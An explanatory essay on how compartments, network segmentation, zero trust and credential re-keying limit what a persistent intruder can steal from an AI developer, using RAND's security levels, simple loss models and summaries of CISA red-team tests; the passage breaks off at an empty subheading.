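# Compartments, segmentation and zero trust as limits on what a persistent intruder can collect

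## What it means to assume a breach, and what an AI developer has to lose

Compartments, network segmentation and zero trust are ways to limit how much an intruder can take from an organisation after getting in. They assume that someone hostile already controls a login or a machine inside and that nobody has noticed. Intelligence agencies have restricted knowledge on this principle for decades, and large companies later applied it to their computer networks. Developers of advanced AI systems now face the same problem, because they hold files and know-how that rivals and foreign states have reason to want.

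An intruder who keeps access to a company's systems can take new material as it is added, as well as everything within reach on arrival. If S is the value of what the intruder can reach on arrival, f the value of new reachable material per month, and T the number of months the access lasts, the loss is S + f × T. Suppose a company has 1,000 sensitive documents and writes 100 more each month. An intruder who can reach all of them would take 1,000 documents in a single night's theft, or 3,400 by keeping access for two years.

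Continuing access matters more when stolen information goes out of date quickly, as AI research does. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a thief who took a developer's methods once and learned nothing afterwards would need roughly eight times the developer's computing power to match its performance two years later (three halvings). Real thieves also read papers and do their own research, so eightfold is an upper bound. A thief with lasting access would not fall behind in this way, because they could keep taking new methods as the developer produced them.

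A persistent intruder is an outsider or insider who keeps access for months or years and collects new material as it appears. The industry usually calls this an "advanced persistent threat", but the word "advanced" can mislead. Microsoft (2012) pointed out that many of these attackers use ordinary, unsophisticated methods, and that they are distinguished by their patience and their determination to get into one particular victim. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) states that most of them persist for years before discovery, but the work it cites concerns the lifetime of undisclosed software flaws, so "years" is better read as an informed estimate than as a measured average. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public, so any count of publicly known cases is too low.

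### One intrusion, from a stolen login to a copied file

At a hypothetical company, a contractor who looks after the meeting-room booking system types a password into a fake sign-in page, and an intruder uses it to log in. This first account is the intruder's foothold, but it gives access to nothing of value because the contractor doesn't work with research files.

The contractor's computer, however, still holds the credentials of a helpdesk technician who repaired it last week. The intruder uses them to log in to other machines as the technician. An administrator of the research file server has left credentials on one of those machines in the same way. Each step from one controlled account or machine to another is called lateral movement. The intruder logs in to the file server as the administrator, finds a design document and copies it to a computer outside the company, which is called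 exfiltration. If nobody notices, the intruder can come back next month for another document.

*Mitigating Pass-the-Hash and Other Credential Theft, version 2* (Jungles, Simos and colleagues, 2014), a Microsoft guide, describes the network as an attacker sees it. It is a graph of machines and accounts, and the attacker looks for any path from the compromised computer to the target. Every stolen credential adds edges to the graph. The paths often look nothing like the way employees work, because the attacker cares only about what an account can open. In the invented case, there was a path from the booking system to the research server that nobody at the company would have drawn.

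### Where "assume breach" came from

Perimeter defence concentrates on the boundary between an organisation's network and the outside world, using firewalls, email filters and logins. Machines inside that boundary largely trust one another. Jungles and colleagues give two reasons why this fails. First, the boundary doesn't stop someone using a compromised but legitimate account, or an employee acting in bad faith. Second, organisations often use the same long-lived administrator passwords for everything from print servers to the domain controller, the machine that checks every login in the company, so one weak machine can give an intruder access to all the others.

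Assuming a breach means designing defences as if an intruder is already inside. The idea has no clear inventor. Debora Plunkett, who headed the part of the US National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for protecting government systems, made an early official statement of it in December 2010, shortly after WikiLeaks began publishing 250,000 American diplomatic cables. According to Fox News, she said the agency had to design its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in". At the same event, Mike McConnell, a former NSA director, went further and cited an outside inspection of major computer systems, which had found that adversaries had penetrated every one of consequence. McConnell by then ran the intelligence business of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, and he gave no details that would allow anyone to check the claim.

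Plunkett's position did not surprise practitioners. The trade publication eWeek called it "old advice", and its columnist Rash (2010) wrote in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step* that good security had always meant designing for breaches and keeping them small. Microsoft did much to spread the slogan. In February 2012 its security chief, Scott Charney, urged companies to "protect, detect, contain and recover", where older practice had stressed prevention and recovery. Jungles and colleagues opened their July 2014 guide with the phrase itself, based on Microsoft's investigations of attacks on its customers. Another Microsoft column, *The world of security defenders verses attackers, hackers and lions*, acknowledged that the phrase had been in use in the industry for some time. Organisations assume a breach in order to plan for one, and the column added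 that this mindset does not necessarily mean they are compromised.

Microsoft's current documentation uses stricter wording, which treats all applications, services, identities and networks, including internal ones, as insecure and already compromised. Much of what the company then describes is practice for a breach. A full-time "red team" attacks Microsoft's own live systems without warning the engineers, and a separate "blue team" has to detect the attack, work out how far the attackers have got and evict them.

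In the formula above, this shortens T. The other way to act on the assumption is to shrink S and f, so that an unnoticed intruder still collects little. The two support each other, since an intruder who has to cross more barriers leaves more for defenders to detect. But they fail under different conditions. Detection depends on somebody reacting in time, and Bianco, a researcher at the security vendor Cisco, argues in *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security* that defenders had assumed, without saying so, that attackers were human. If an AI-driven attack goes from first entry to theft in minutes, human analysts cannot keep up. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it does favour limits that are in place before the intruder arrives.

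Jungles and colleagues concede that a determined attacker may find a weak link in even a very restricted network, and that only several layers of obstacles will then contain the intrusion. Three kinds of barrier provide most of this protection.

Segmentation splits a network into parts and allows traffic between them only along explicitly permitted paths, so the contractor's computer in the example would have had no route to the research server.

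A zero trust system separately checks the identity, device and need behind each attempt to open a file or service, and does not trust a request just because it comes from the office network. Microsoft's *Using Zero Trust principles to protect against sophisticated attacks like Solorigate* (2021), written after the spying campaign that used tampered SolarWinds software, lists the user's history, the device's health, the session and the sensitivity of the resource among the things to weigh.

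Under need-to-know, people get only the information their task requires, whatever their rank or clearance, so a hijacked account or a disloyal employee can expose only that information.

### Weights and algorithmic insights

An AI developer has two main assets to protect from theft, and they differ in almost every respect that matters to a defender.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a file, and whoever has the file can run the model. RAND focused on them in 2024 because they are the product of the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that make training expensive. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), by its estimate at the time. A thief also needs to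 know the model's architecture, the structure set before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

The size of a frontier model's weights makes an unauthorised copy easier to spot or block. RAND put frontier models at terabytes and expected them to grow. If a defender held outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about three months to leave. The weights can also stay on a small number of guarded servers. Most people who work with a model need its answers, or some narrow operation on it, and software can provide those without letting anyone read the whole file. The main constraint is that a commercial model has to answer customers online at all hours, so its developer cannot keep it offline.

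Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include methods for designing and training a model, improving it after the main training run, running it more cheaply, and getting better answers from it. This knowledge has no single location. The same training recipe may exist in code on several laptops, an internal document, a chat thread and the memory of the people who wrote it, and a thief needs only one of these.

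Insights vary greatly in size. A bespoke training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which gives it some natural protection, while a tuning trick may take two sentences to describe. Participants in RAND's workshop for the 2026 study thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. At a limit of one megabit per second, sending a weight file takes three months, but sending a thousand-character description takes less than a hundredth of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a developer cannot count on its best ideas being the large ones.

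The study lists 44 routes by which an insight might leak, six of them specific to insights. Its experts worried most about leaks through people, including recruited employees, former staff and those who talk too freely at conferences. This is the judgement of twenty specialists and isn't based on a count of actual thefts, but it follows fairly directly from the fact that people carry the knowledge in their heads.

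Whether stolen weights or stolen research insights are the greater loss depends on the thief. A thief with the weights can run or adapt the model at once, without doing any research. An insight confers what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to one model after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every later language model of their own far more usable. Insights give this advantage only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to train models, so a state with its own laboratories might well prefer them, while a criminal gang would want the weights.

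New weights worth stealing appear only when a training run produces them, perhaps a few times a year, while insights accumulate every working day. An intruder who keeps access therefore gains more than a one-time thief largely by collecting insights, which are harder to confine than weights. But weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting the weights as a precondition for protecting the insights.

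### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the protection needed against each class.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers running untargeted mass attacks | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
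| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure |
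| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. In 2026 RAND published a parallel scale for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, which uses the same five classes of attacker.

From SL3 upwards, RAND explicitly tells defenders to assume that the attacker already has unexpected access, whether as an employee, through an unknown software flaw or by having studied the system longer than its own developers. It advises them to reduce the number of people and programs that can access the weights, and to have two independent layers of security in case one fails. RAND excludes insiders from the threats that SL2 addresses, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

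RAND built the levels from interviews with 32 experts, who agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers and much less about states. It offers the lists of measures as calibration, not as a complete standard. Its estimates of what each class of attacker can do are for a single attempt, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. Under RAND's definition, the top cyber-capable states can run an SL4-class operation more than 100 times a year. If a system stops 95% of such operations and a state makes twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The level does not specify how much a successful operation could collect, or for how long.

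## How dividing an organisation lowers the total loss, with a worked example

How much an organisation gains from dividing itself depends on how easily an intruder can cross between parts and whether a single set of systems controls them all. A small model illustrates this, using round probabilities that are not taken from any real network.

The same company as before has 1,000 documents and adds 100 each month. If the original 1,000 count as one unit, the company adds r = 0.1 units a month. An intruder who can reach everything until the company evicts them after T months takes 1 + rT units, or 3.4 units over two years.

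Suppose the company sorts its documents into N compartments of equal value. A compartment is a body of information with its own list of authorised people and its own controls. In the best case, the intruder never leaves the compartment where they landed, and the loss falls to (1 + rT)/N. With 20 compartments that is 0.17 units, or 170 documents. The division applies to new output as well as to the archive, so an intruder who stays on collects five new documents a month instead of 100.

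### When the intruder can cross

Suppose that defenders detect each attempt to enter another compartment with probability d, that detection ends the intrusion, and that every undetected attempt succeeds. The intruder then gets one further compartment with probability 1 − d, a second with probability (1 − d)², and so on through the N − 1 others. The sum of these is the expected number of further compartments:

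((1 − d)/d) × (1 − (1 − d)ᴺ⁻¹)

With 20 compartments and d = 0.25, the intruder gets into about 3 more on average, for a total of about 4 counting the one they started in. With d = 0.05, they get into about 12 more, for a total of about 13.

As N grows, the number of compartments the intruder gets approaches 1/d. At d = 0.25 the intruder gets about four. A company that splits each of its 20 compartments in two therefore still loses about four, but each is half the size. At d = 0.05 the limit is 20, and a company with 20 compartments loses most of them before anyone notices.

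A barrier that blocks an attempt without raising an alarm does less for d than it seems to, because a patient intruder can try again. Suppose a barrier silently blocks 97% of attempts, lets 2% through and alerts the defenders to 1%. The silent blocks only delay the intruder, who keeps trying until they either get through or set off the alarm, so the chance of detection before success is 1/(1 + 2), or a third. *Farsighted Risk Mitigation of Lateral Movement Using Dynamic Cognitive Honeypots* (2020) models the same accumulation, in which an attacker moving from machine to machine, given enough time, reaches segregated ones that no outside attack could have hit directly.

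### When one system opens everything

Compartments usually share a login service (such as a domain controller), a system that manages encryption keys, backups, and the administrators who run them. An intruder who captures this shared administration layer can open every compartment. If q is the probability that this happens during an intrusion, the expected number of compartments lost is (1 − q) × 4 + q × 20. For q = 0.2, that is about 7 of the 20 compartments, up from 4 when q = 0.

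The shared layer changes the chance of the worst outcome much more than it changes the average loss. Without it, the intruder takes all 20 compartments only by making 19 crossings unnoticed, which happens 0.4% of the time. With the shared layer, the chance of losing all 20 is just over 20%.

q can be about 0.2 even if no single system is especially weak. If the layer consists of four systems, each falls with a probability of 5%, and any one of them opens everything, then q = 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues) studies attackers who quietly take over several systems, and *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) summarises its two cases. The attacker needs only one system in an OR model, like this one, but all of them in an AND model. If an intruder needed both the login service and a separately run key system, and the two failed independently, q would be 0.05 × 0.05, or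 0.25%. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues) recommends this design for keys and sensitive data. Splitting a secret across several servers, all of which a thief must control, multiplies the effort of the theft by the number of servers. The benefit disappears if the same administrator can log in to all of them.

A company can look well divided even when a single system is linked to every compartment. *How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) proposes measuring division by the share of pairs of machines that policy forbids to communicate. Checking 97 random pairs is enough to estimate that share to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. For example, a company might have 20 compartments with no links to one another and one administration system linked to each. Counting each of these as a single point gives 210 pairs, of which policy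 forbids 190, so the company scores 0.90 even though every compartment is one step from the administration system.

### Which of the three matters most

When N is well above 1/d, the expected share of the archive lost is roughly q + (1 − q)/(dN). The number of compartments, N, and the chance of detection, d, appear only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect. Neither can reduce the expected share lost below the probability q.

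| Case | N | d | q | Expected share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 36% |
| Twice as many compartments | 40 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 28% |
| Twice the detection | 20 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 28% |
| Half the shared-layer risk | 20 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 28% |
| Five times as many compartments | 100 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 23% |
| Many compartments, well-protected layer | 100 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 6% |
| Weak detection | 20 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 71% |
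| Weak detection, no shared-layer risk | 20 | 0.05 | 0 | 64% |

At the starting point, 1/(dN) and q are both 0.2, so all three improvements are worth about the same. Extra compartments do little beyond that, and going from 20 to 100 still leaves the company losing 23% on average. Cutting the shared-layer risk to 2% as well brings the loss down to 6%. For a company with weak detection, removing the shared-layer risk entirely only cuts the loss from 71% to 64%, so it should work on noticing crossings first. An organisation that already has reasonable division and monitoring has most to gain from protecting the layer its compartments share. More compartments may also mean more administrators and keys, which would push q up.

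### What happens when the assumptions fail

The model treats crossings as independent, each with the same chance of detection, but real intruders differ in skill. Suppose half of all intruders are clumsy and half are skilled, and defenders notice 45% of the clumsy intruders' crossings and 5% of the skilled ones'. The average is still 25%, but clumsy intruders take about 2 compartments and skilled ones about 13, so the expected loss is 7.5 of 20 instead of 4. This increase is slightly larger than the one from the 20% shared-layer risk, even though no shared layer fails. An intruder who has crossed one boundary unnoticed is probably skilled, and will probably get across the next one too. Identical software on every boundary has a similar effect, because one undisclosed flaw opens them all. A defender worried about a state should therefore use the detection rate for that state's operators, which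 may be far below the average over all attackers.

The assumption that all compartments hold equal value is also unrealistic. If one of the 20 compartments holds half of the total value and the other 19 share the rest evenly, an intruder who wanders at random still takes a fifth of the total on average. But few intruders who have studied their target will wander at random. An intruder who starts in an ordinary compartment and goes straight for the valuable one gets in three times out of four, and takes about 46% of the total on average before being detected. Raising the probability of detection at that boundary alone from 0.25 to 0.75 cuts the figure to about 17%. Extra effort at a few boundaries can therefore reduce the loss more than applying one standard everywhere.

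More detailed models do not assume the same chance for every crossing. *D2M* (2020) scores a network's vulnerability from its connections, the location of credentials and the machine the intruder enters first. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) computes a separate probability for each pair of machines, then averages them to get the chance of moving between two random machines within a set number of steps. These probabilities are hard to find. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) mapped a real enterprise with 5,863 users and 4,474 machines from its logs and simulated intruders who started from five machines chosen at random, but it used random numbers for the chances of compromise. The uncertainty about d is therefore as large there as in the 20-compartment example.

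### What a long stay is worth to the intruder

The calculations so far have assumed that a detected intruder loses only the compartments they had yet to enter. A persistent intruder also loses the future output of those they already hold, which gives them a reason to stop crossing into new ones. Suppose an intruder who sits still can stay for two years, and each compartment yields its archive at once, counted as 1 unit, and another 2.4 units over the two years. One more crossing has a 75% chance of gaining 3.4 units and a 25% chance of losing the 2.4 units still to come from every compartment already held. On average, an intruder who holds four compartments gains by crossing (2.55 units gained against 2.4 lost), but one who holds five loses (2.55 against 3).

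If the intruder makes all the crossings on arrival and stops at five, the expected loss is about 340 documents, a tenth of the 3,400 that the undivided company loses. Adding a 20% chance that the intruder captures the shared layer and then reads everything for two years raises the expected loss to about 950 documents, 680 of them from that case. The strongest reason to expect correlated failure to dominate the total is that it removes both the limit on reach and the intruder's reason for restraint.

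### Re-keying and the FlipIt game

Defenders can also shorten an undetected intruder's stay by re-keying, which means replacing credentials, keys or machines on a schedule so that stolen access expires. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses how often to do this. It starts from the premise Plunkett had stated for the NSA, that attackers will sometimes take complete control. Three of the four co-authors worked at the research laboratories of RSA, a security company that had itself suffered a serious breach.

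FlipIt is a game between a defender and an attacker who both want control of one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, but each move has a cost. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player must move to find out who held the resource. Each tries to hold it for as much of the time as possible while limiting the total cost of moves.

Suppose the intruder regains access a times a month and the defender re-keys b times, where b is larger. Both act at regular intervals, and neither knows the other's timing. The intruder gets in between any two consecutive re-keyings with probability a/b. When they do, their entry is equally likely to fall anywhere in that gap, so on average they keep control for half of it. The intruder therefore holds the resource for a/(2b) of the time. If the intruder re-enters monthly and the defender re-keys daily,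 that share is 1/60, or 12 hours in a 30-day month.

If the intruder moves faster than the defender, the share becomes 1 − b/(2a). If the defender re-keys every three months and the intruder re-enters monthly, the intruder is in control five-sixths of the time. A quarterly password change, which Bowers and colleagues describe as common practice, would do little against such an intruder.

A fixed schedule is also weak because an intruder can learn it by noticing roughly when a stolen password stops working. Van Dijk and colleagues show that an intruder who re-enters just after each re-keying holds the resource practically all the time. Against daily re-keying, that takes an entry every day, but a single well-timed entry a month still gives 24 hours of access, compared with an average of 12 for an untimed one. Re-keying at random intervals removes this weakness because past changes don't help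 predict the next. If the gaps average one day, an intruder who enters every day holds the resource about 63% of the time instead of nearly 100%. However, an intruder who enters once a month without timing it holds the resource 1/30 of the time, twice the share under a fixed schedule, because random gaps vary in length and an entry is more likely to land in a long one.

Re-keying can make an intruder give up if it happens so often that holding the resource between two re-keyings is worth less than the cost of getting back in. In an example by Bowers and colleagues, an attack costs $10,000 and yields 10,000 keys, each worth $4 a year to the thief. Holding all the keys for three months earns the thief $10,000, so rotating them slightly more often than that removes the profit, at a cost to the defender of about $4 per key per year. This result depends heavily on the $4 value. If each key were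 worth $4,000 a year to a foreign state, the defender would have to rotate roughly every two hours. States seem unlikely to give up for this reason unless re-keying is almost free. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest using virtual machines for this purpose, because software can restore them cheaply from a clean copy.

The game assumes that nobody can control only part of the resource, a rule that *BG-FlipIn* (2025) makes explicit, so it fits one compartment better than an entire organisation. A defender with many compartments has to divide re-keying among them. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) studies this problem for defenders and attackers with fixed budgets. If a defender spreads 30 re-keyings a month evenly across 20 compartments, each gets 1.5, and an intruder who re-enters one chosen compartment every month holds it for a third of the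 time. Re-keying also does not remove a disloyal employee, who receives new credentials along with everyone else, or an intruder inside the system that issues them.

### Material already copied stays copied

FlipIt measures the share of time in control, which suits a server that an attacker wants to keep using. That share is a poor measure of theft, because an intruder who gets in for 12 hours a month can copy the whole archive on the first visit. On each later visit the intruder can collect the past month's new documents, because those documents are still there. With daily re-keying and monthly re-entry, the intruder has access for 1/60 of the time and may still end up with nearly all of the 3,400 documents.

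*FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016) models a version of the game closer to this case. The attacker gains something while still working towards full control, a one-off reward on achieving it, and a steady income afterwards. A reset may remove only part of the attacker's foothold, and the defender cannot undo leaks that have already happened. In this model, the defender should reset more often when attackers gain full control faster, and less often when resets cost more. In one example, doubling the cost of a reset from 0.2 to 0.4 lengthened the best interval between resets from 0.87 to 1.47 units of time. At a cost of 0.7, resetting was no longer worthwhile. These results come from chosen parameters, and Farhang and Grossklags left a comparison with data on real leaks to later work.

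Re-keying limits theft mainly by forcing the intruder to break in again, with a new risk of detection each time. If that risk is 10% per return, an intruder who tries to return monthly for 24 months succeeds about 8 times on average before being detected, by the same sum as for crossings between compartments. The expected loss falls from 3,400 documents to about 1,830. All of the saving comes from new output, because the intruder took the original 1,000 documents on the first visit, a loss that only division could have reduced.

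Short visits do protect files too large to copy in a single visit. If outgoing traffic is limited to one megabit per second, an intruder can send out 5.4 gigabytes in a 12-hour visit. Copying a one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 185 monthly visits, or more than 15 years, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then. But copying a thousand research documents of one megabyte each would take a little over two hours.

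## Network segments, and whether they stop a patient intruder or only slow one

Re-keying does not limit what an intruder copies on the first visit, so an organisation that wants to limit this has to divide its network into segments.

### How a segment works

Most divided networks start with a few large zones, such as office computers, servers and machines that face the internet. A firewall between two zones compares each connection with a list of rules. Under a default-deny rule, it drops everything the list doesn't allow. For the meeting-room contractor's computer, the list might contain only the booking system and the mail server, so an intruder on that computer couldn't reach the research server from it, even with a stolen administrator login.

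People who need to cross between zones usually go through a gateway, also called a jump server or bastion. This hardened machine is the only permitted way into a segment, so defenders can log every crossing there and require a second proof of identity. Many organisations also have administrators manage servers from dedicated machines on a separate network. An intruder on an ordinary office computer then has no route to a server's administrative functions, even with the right password.

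Outbound filtering limits the connections that leave a segment. An intruder's software on a server normally has to contact the intruder to receive instructions and send out files. If the server can't open connections to the internet, the intruder has to find another machine to relay the traffic.

An intruder in a large network segment can still reach many machines. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), a planning guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the example of a data centre with all its servers in one segment, where any compromised computer in the organisation could reach every server. Microsegmentation uses smaller segments, as small as a single machine or workload, so that each server can contact only the servers it needs for its job.

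An organisation can enforce these rules in several places. Routers and network firewalls work with old equipment, but they have limited information about the user or program behind a connection. A firewall on each machine has more information and stays with a laptop when it moves, but someone has to install and maintain every one, and some industrial and older devices can't run them. A hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer, can also enforce the rules for those machines.

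A host firewall runs on the machine it restricts, so an intruder with administrator rights there may be able to change its rules. A CISA red team changed the firewall rules on a domain controller during a 2023 test, and the organisation's monitoring missed both the change and its reversal. A rule in the hypervisor is enforced outside the virtual machine, so the intruder would have to break into a second system to change it.

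A fully isolated segment has no network connection to anything else, which removes every remote path, and people carry data in and out on physical media. An AI developer cannot practically isolate the servers that answer customers online, but it could isolate an archive of old research or a machine that holds master keys.

### Counting the paths

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines. If any machine can contact any other, an intruder has 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 possible steps from one machine to another. Dividing the machines into ten sealed segments of 100 reduces this to 10 × 100 × 99 = 99,000 steps, about 90% fewer, and an intruder who lands on one machine can reach at most 100 machines.

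Now the company adds one server that distributes software updates, and lets it connect to every machine and accept connections from every machine. This adds only 2,000 directed pairs, for a total of 101,000, but it puts any machine at most two steps from any other. An intruder who can take over the update server can reach every machine in the company.

The number of permitted pairs is therefore a poor guide to how many machines an intruder can reach, because segmentation reduces reach only where the permitted paths do not connect. If the company went further and allowed each machine to contact only five others, 5,000 pairs would remain. If those contacts were chosen at random, an intruder who could exploit every permitted path would still reach about 99% of the machines, mostly within five or six steps.

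A few forgotten rules are enough to join network segments. Ten segments form 45 pairs. Suppose each pair has a 10% chance of a leftover path that lets a machine in one segment and a machine in the other contact each other. On average, there are 4.5 such paths and the intruder reaches about three segments. If the chance is 20%, the averages rise to nine paths and nearly seven segments.

| Network of 1,000 machines | Permitted directed pairs | Machines an intruder can get to, on average |
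|---|---|---|
| Flat | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten sealed segments | 99,000 | 100 |
| Ten segments and one shared update server | 101,000 | All |
| Ten segments, leftover paths between 10% of pairs | About 99,009 | About 300 |
| Ten segments, leftover paths between 20% of pairs | About 99,018 | About 680 |
| Five random contacts per machine | 5,000 | About 990 |

In the fifth row, permitting 18 of nearly a million pairs multiplies the intruder's reach almost sevenfold. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the intruder can use every path. A path may lead to a well-maintained machine that the intruder can't break into, or may carry only one harmless kind of traffic.

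### Why segments erode

Forgotten paths between network segments can arise in several ordinary ways. An engineer opens a path for a weekend migration and doesn't close it. A supplier's product needs access to two segments, and the firewall exception stays in place after the contract ends. Someone connects a computer to two networks at once (a dual-homed machine), and traffic can then pass through that computer and bypass the firewall.

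According to CISA's guide, fine-grained segments leave less room for lateral movement than coarse ones but are harder to develop, deploy and maintain. Each new application or changed workflow may need new rules. To write the rules, an organisation has to know what each system depends on, and it often learns this only by watching the system's traffic. CISA suggests first running a new policy in a permissive mode, which flags violations without blocking them. This is sensible during a rollout, but a policy left in that mode will not itself stop an intruder.

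Older systems also need exceptions. In one case CISA describes, an organisation routed all access to its internal applications through a central checkpoint, then closed the direct paths, except possibly those that legacy systems still needed. Exempting these systems is awkward because they also tend to have the weakest protection.

CISA also recommends managing segmentation policy centrally, because rules spread across many products are hard to check. The advice is reasonable, but a system that can rewrite every rule is part of the shared administration layer, and an intruder who takes control of it can open any segment. An organisation that centralises its rules must therefore protect that system at least as well as the most valuable segment behind it.

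Legitimate administration tools are a bigger problem than forgotten firewall rules. Administrators need to install software, reset machines and run commands across the whole organisation, so the firewalls have to let their tools through. An intruder who controls one of these tools can move between segments without violating the segmentation policy, and the traffic looks like ordinary maintenance.

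### What CISA's red teams found

CISA's teams break into American organisations that have agreed to be tested, then report what worked. Its published tests are the best public evidence on segmentation, because the teams attacked working networks for months and most of the defenders didn't know about the test.

| Organisation tested | What the team took | What held | Did the defenders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
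| Large infrastructure operator, 2022 | Domain controller, machines at several sites | Two sensitive business systems | No |
| Federal agency, 2023 | One whole enclave, the whole Windows network, a partner's machine | The boundary between the two networks, until the team had Windows credentials | Not before CISA told them |
| Infrastructure operator, published November 2024 | Domain controller, some sensitive systems | The industrial control network | Yes, after CISA reported the way in |
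| Government services body, published August 2026 | Domain, cloud services, every sensitive system targeted | Nothing reported | No |
| Water utility, published August 2026 | Domain, cloud services, the gateway to the control network | The control network behind the gateway | Yes, within minutes |

#### The segmented operator

In 2022, CISA spent three months testing the security of a large infrastructure organisation (CISA, 2023). The organisation had divided its network logically and geographically and regularly paid for security tests. The team got in by sending phishing emails to employees and then had to work through those divisions.

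The team got past the segmentation mainly through shared systems. Firewall rules let the central server for managing Windows software connect to its counterparts at all the other sites. At one site, only the domain controllers could cross between the public and private parts of the network, so the team took them over and crossed there. It later took over the system that managed employees' devices, which gave it full control of every connected workstation. All these paths were permitted, and the company needed most of them for routine work.

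The boundaries around two sensitive business systems did hold during the test. The systems sat in separate networks, and their administrators used workstations with local firewalls. The team got control of three workstations next to these systems. A request for a second proof of identity stopped the team from reaching one system. The team had a plan for reaching the other that CISA considered viable, but the test ended after three months, before the team could try it. CISA listed the segmentation of these systems among the organisation's strengths, though a state operator could have continued for longer than three months.

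The defenders noticed none of this. In a second phase, the team tried to provoke them with 13 conspicuous actions, but ten drew no reaction. The ten included copying a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network and creating new accounts with control of the whole domain.

#### The federal agency

In a test that CISA reported in 2024, a red team spent about eight months of 2023 inside a US federal civilian agency. For the first five months the team simulated a foreign state's operation without telling the defenders, and for the remaining three it worked with them. The team entered through an unpatched web server and took over an entire enclave of Solaris servers, but then failed to get into the agency's Windows network.

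CISA attributes the team's initial failure to move between the two networks to a lack of credentials, so the failure does not show that segmentation worked. Once the team had stolen Windows credentials by another route, it showed that it could move between the networks undetected. It then took over the whole Windows network, found no noticeable extra protection around the most sensitive servers, and crossed into a partner organisation's network. CISA reported that the agency's internal servers could contact almost any other machine in the domain, whatever its purpose or location. The agency's staff also discovered that several firewalls in the Solaris part had been accidentally misconfigured or switched off.

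Outbound filtering was also weak. Most machines, including domain controllers, could connect to large ranges of addresses at a commercial cloud provider. One afternoon, a fault caused the team's software to send 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. After five months, the team told the agency's security staff about its presence.

#### The operator that fought back

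CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes a test of about three months at another infrastructure organisation. The testers got in through a hidden access tool that an earlier security test had left on a web server. The organisation had not properly separated its internet-facing zone from its internal network, and the testers took about two weeks to capture a domain controller.

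Most of the organisation's Linux servers had no direct internet access, which should have made them hard to control from outside. But any machine could reach the internet through a single internal server, and the team bypassed the restriction by relaying its traffic through it. The team also read the files of hundreds of users because the organisation had relaxed a default protection on a shared drive to accommodate several old systems.

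The defenders did better here than in the earlier tests. After CISA reported the web server problem through official channels, the defenders hunted for the intruders and cut the team's access to four machines. CISA says the defenders delayed the team's access to many sensitive systems and forced it to spend time rebuilding its position. Eventually the defenders agreed to stand down so that the test could continue. The team still got into six sensitive systems in six separate address ranges, all through one server that ran automated administration tasks. The defenders detected this because the times and durations of logins with an administrator's key didn't match its usual pattern. CISA noted that in a real attack the organisation would have had to shut the server down, which would have seriously affected its business.

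The team never found a path to the network that held the industrial control equipment. It also tried to reach other sensitive networks by taking over administrators' workstations that staff used on those networks too. It waited several weeks for one to connect from such a network, but as far as the team could tell, none did. A laptop that moves between networks links them as a dual-homed machine does, except that it connects to them at different times.

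#### Two organisations under the same attack

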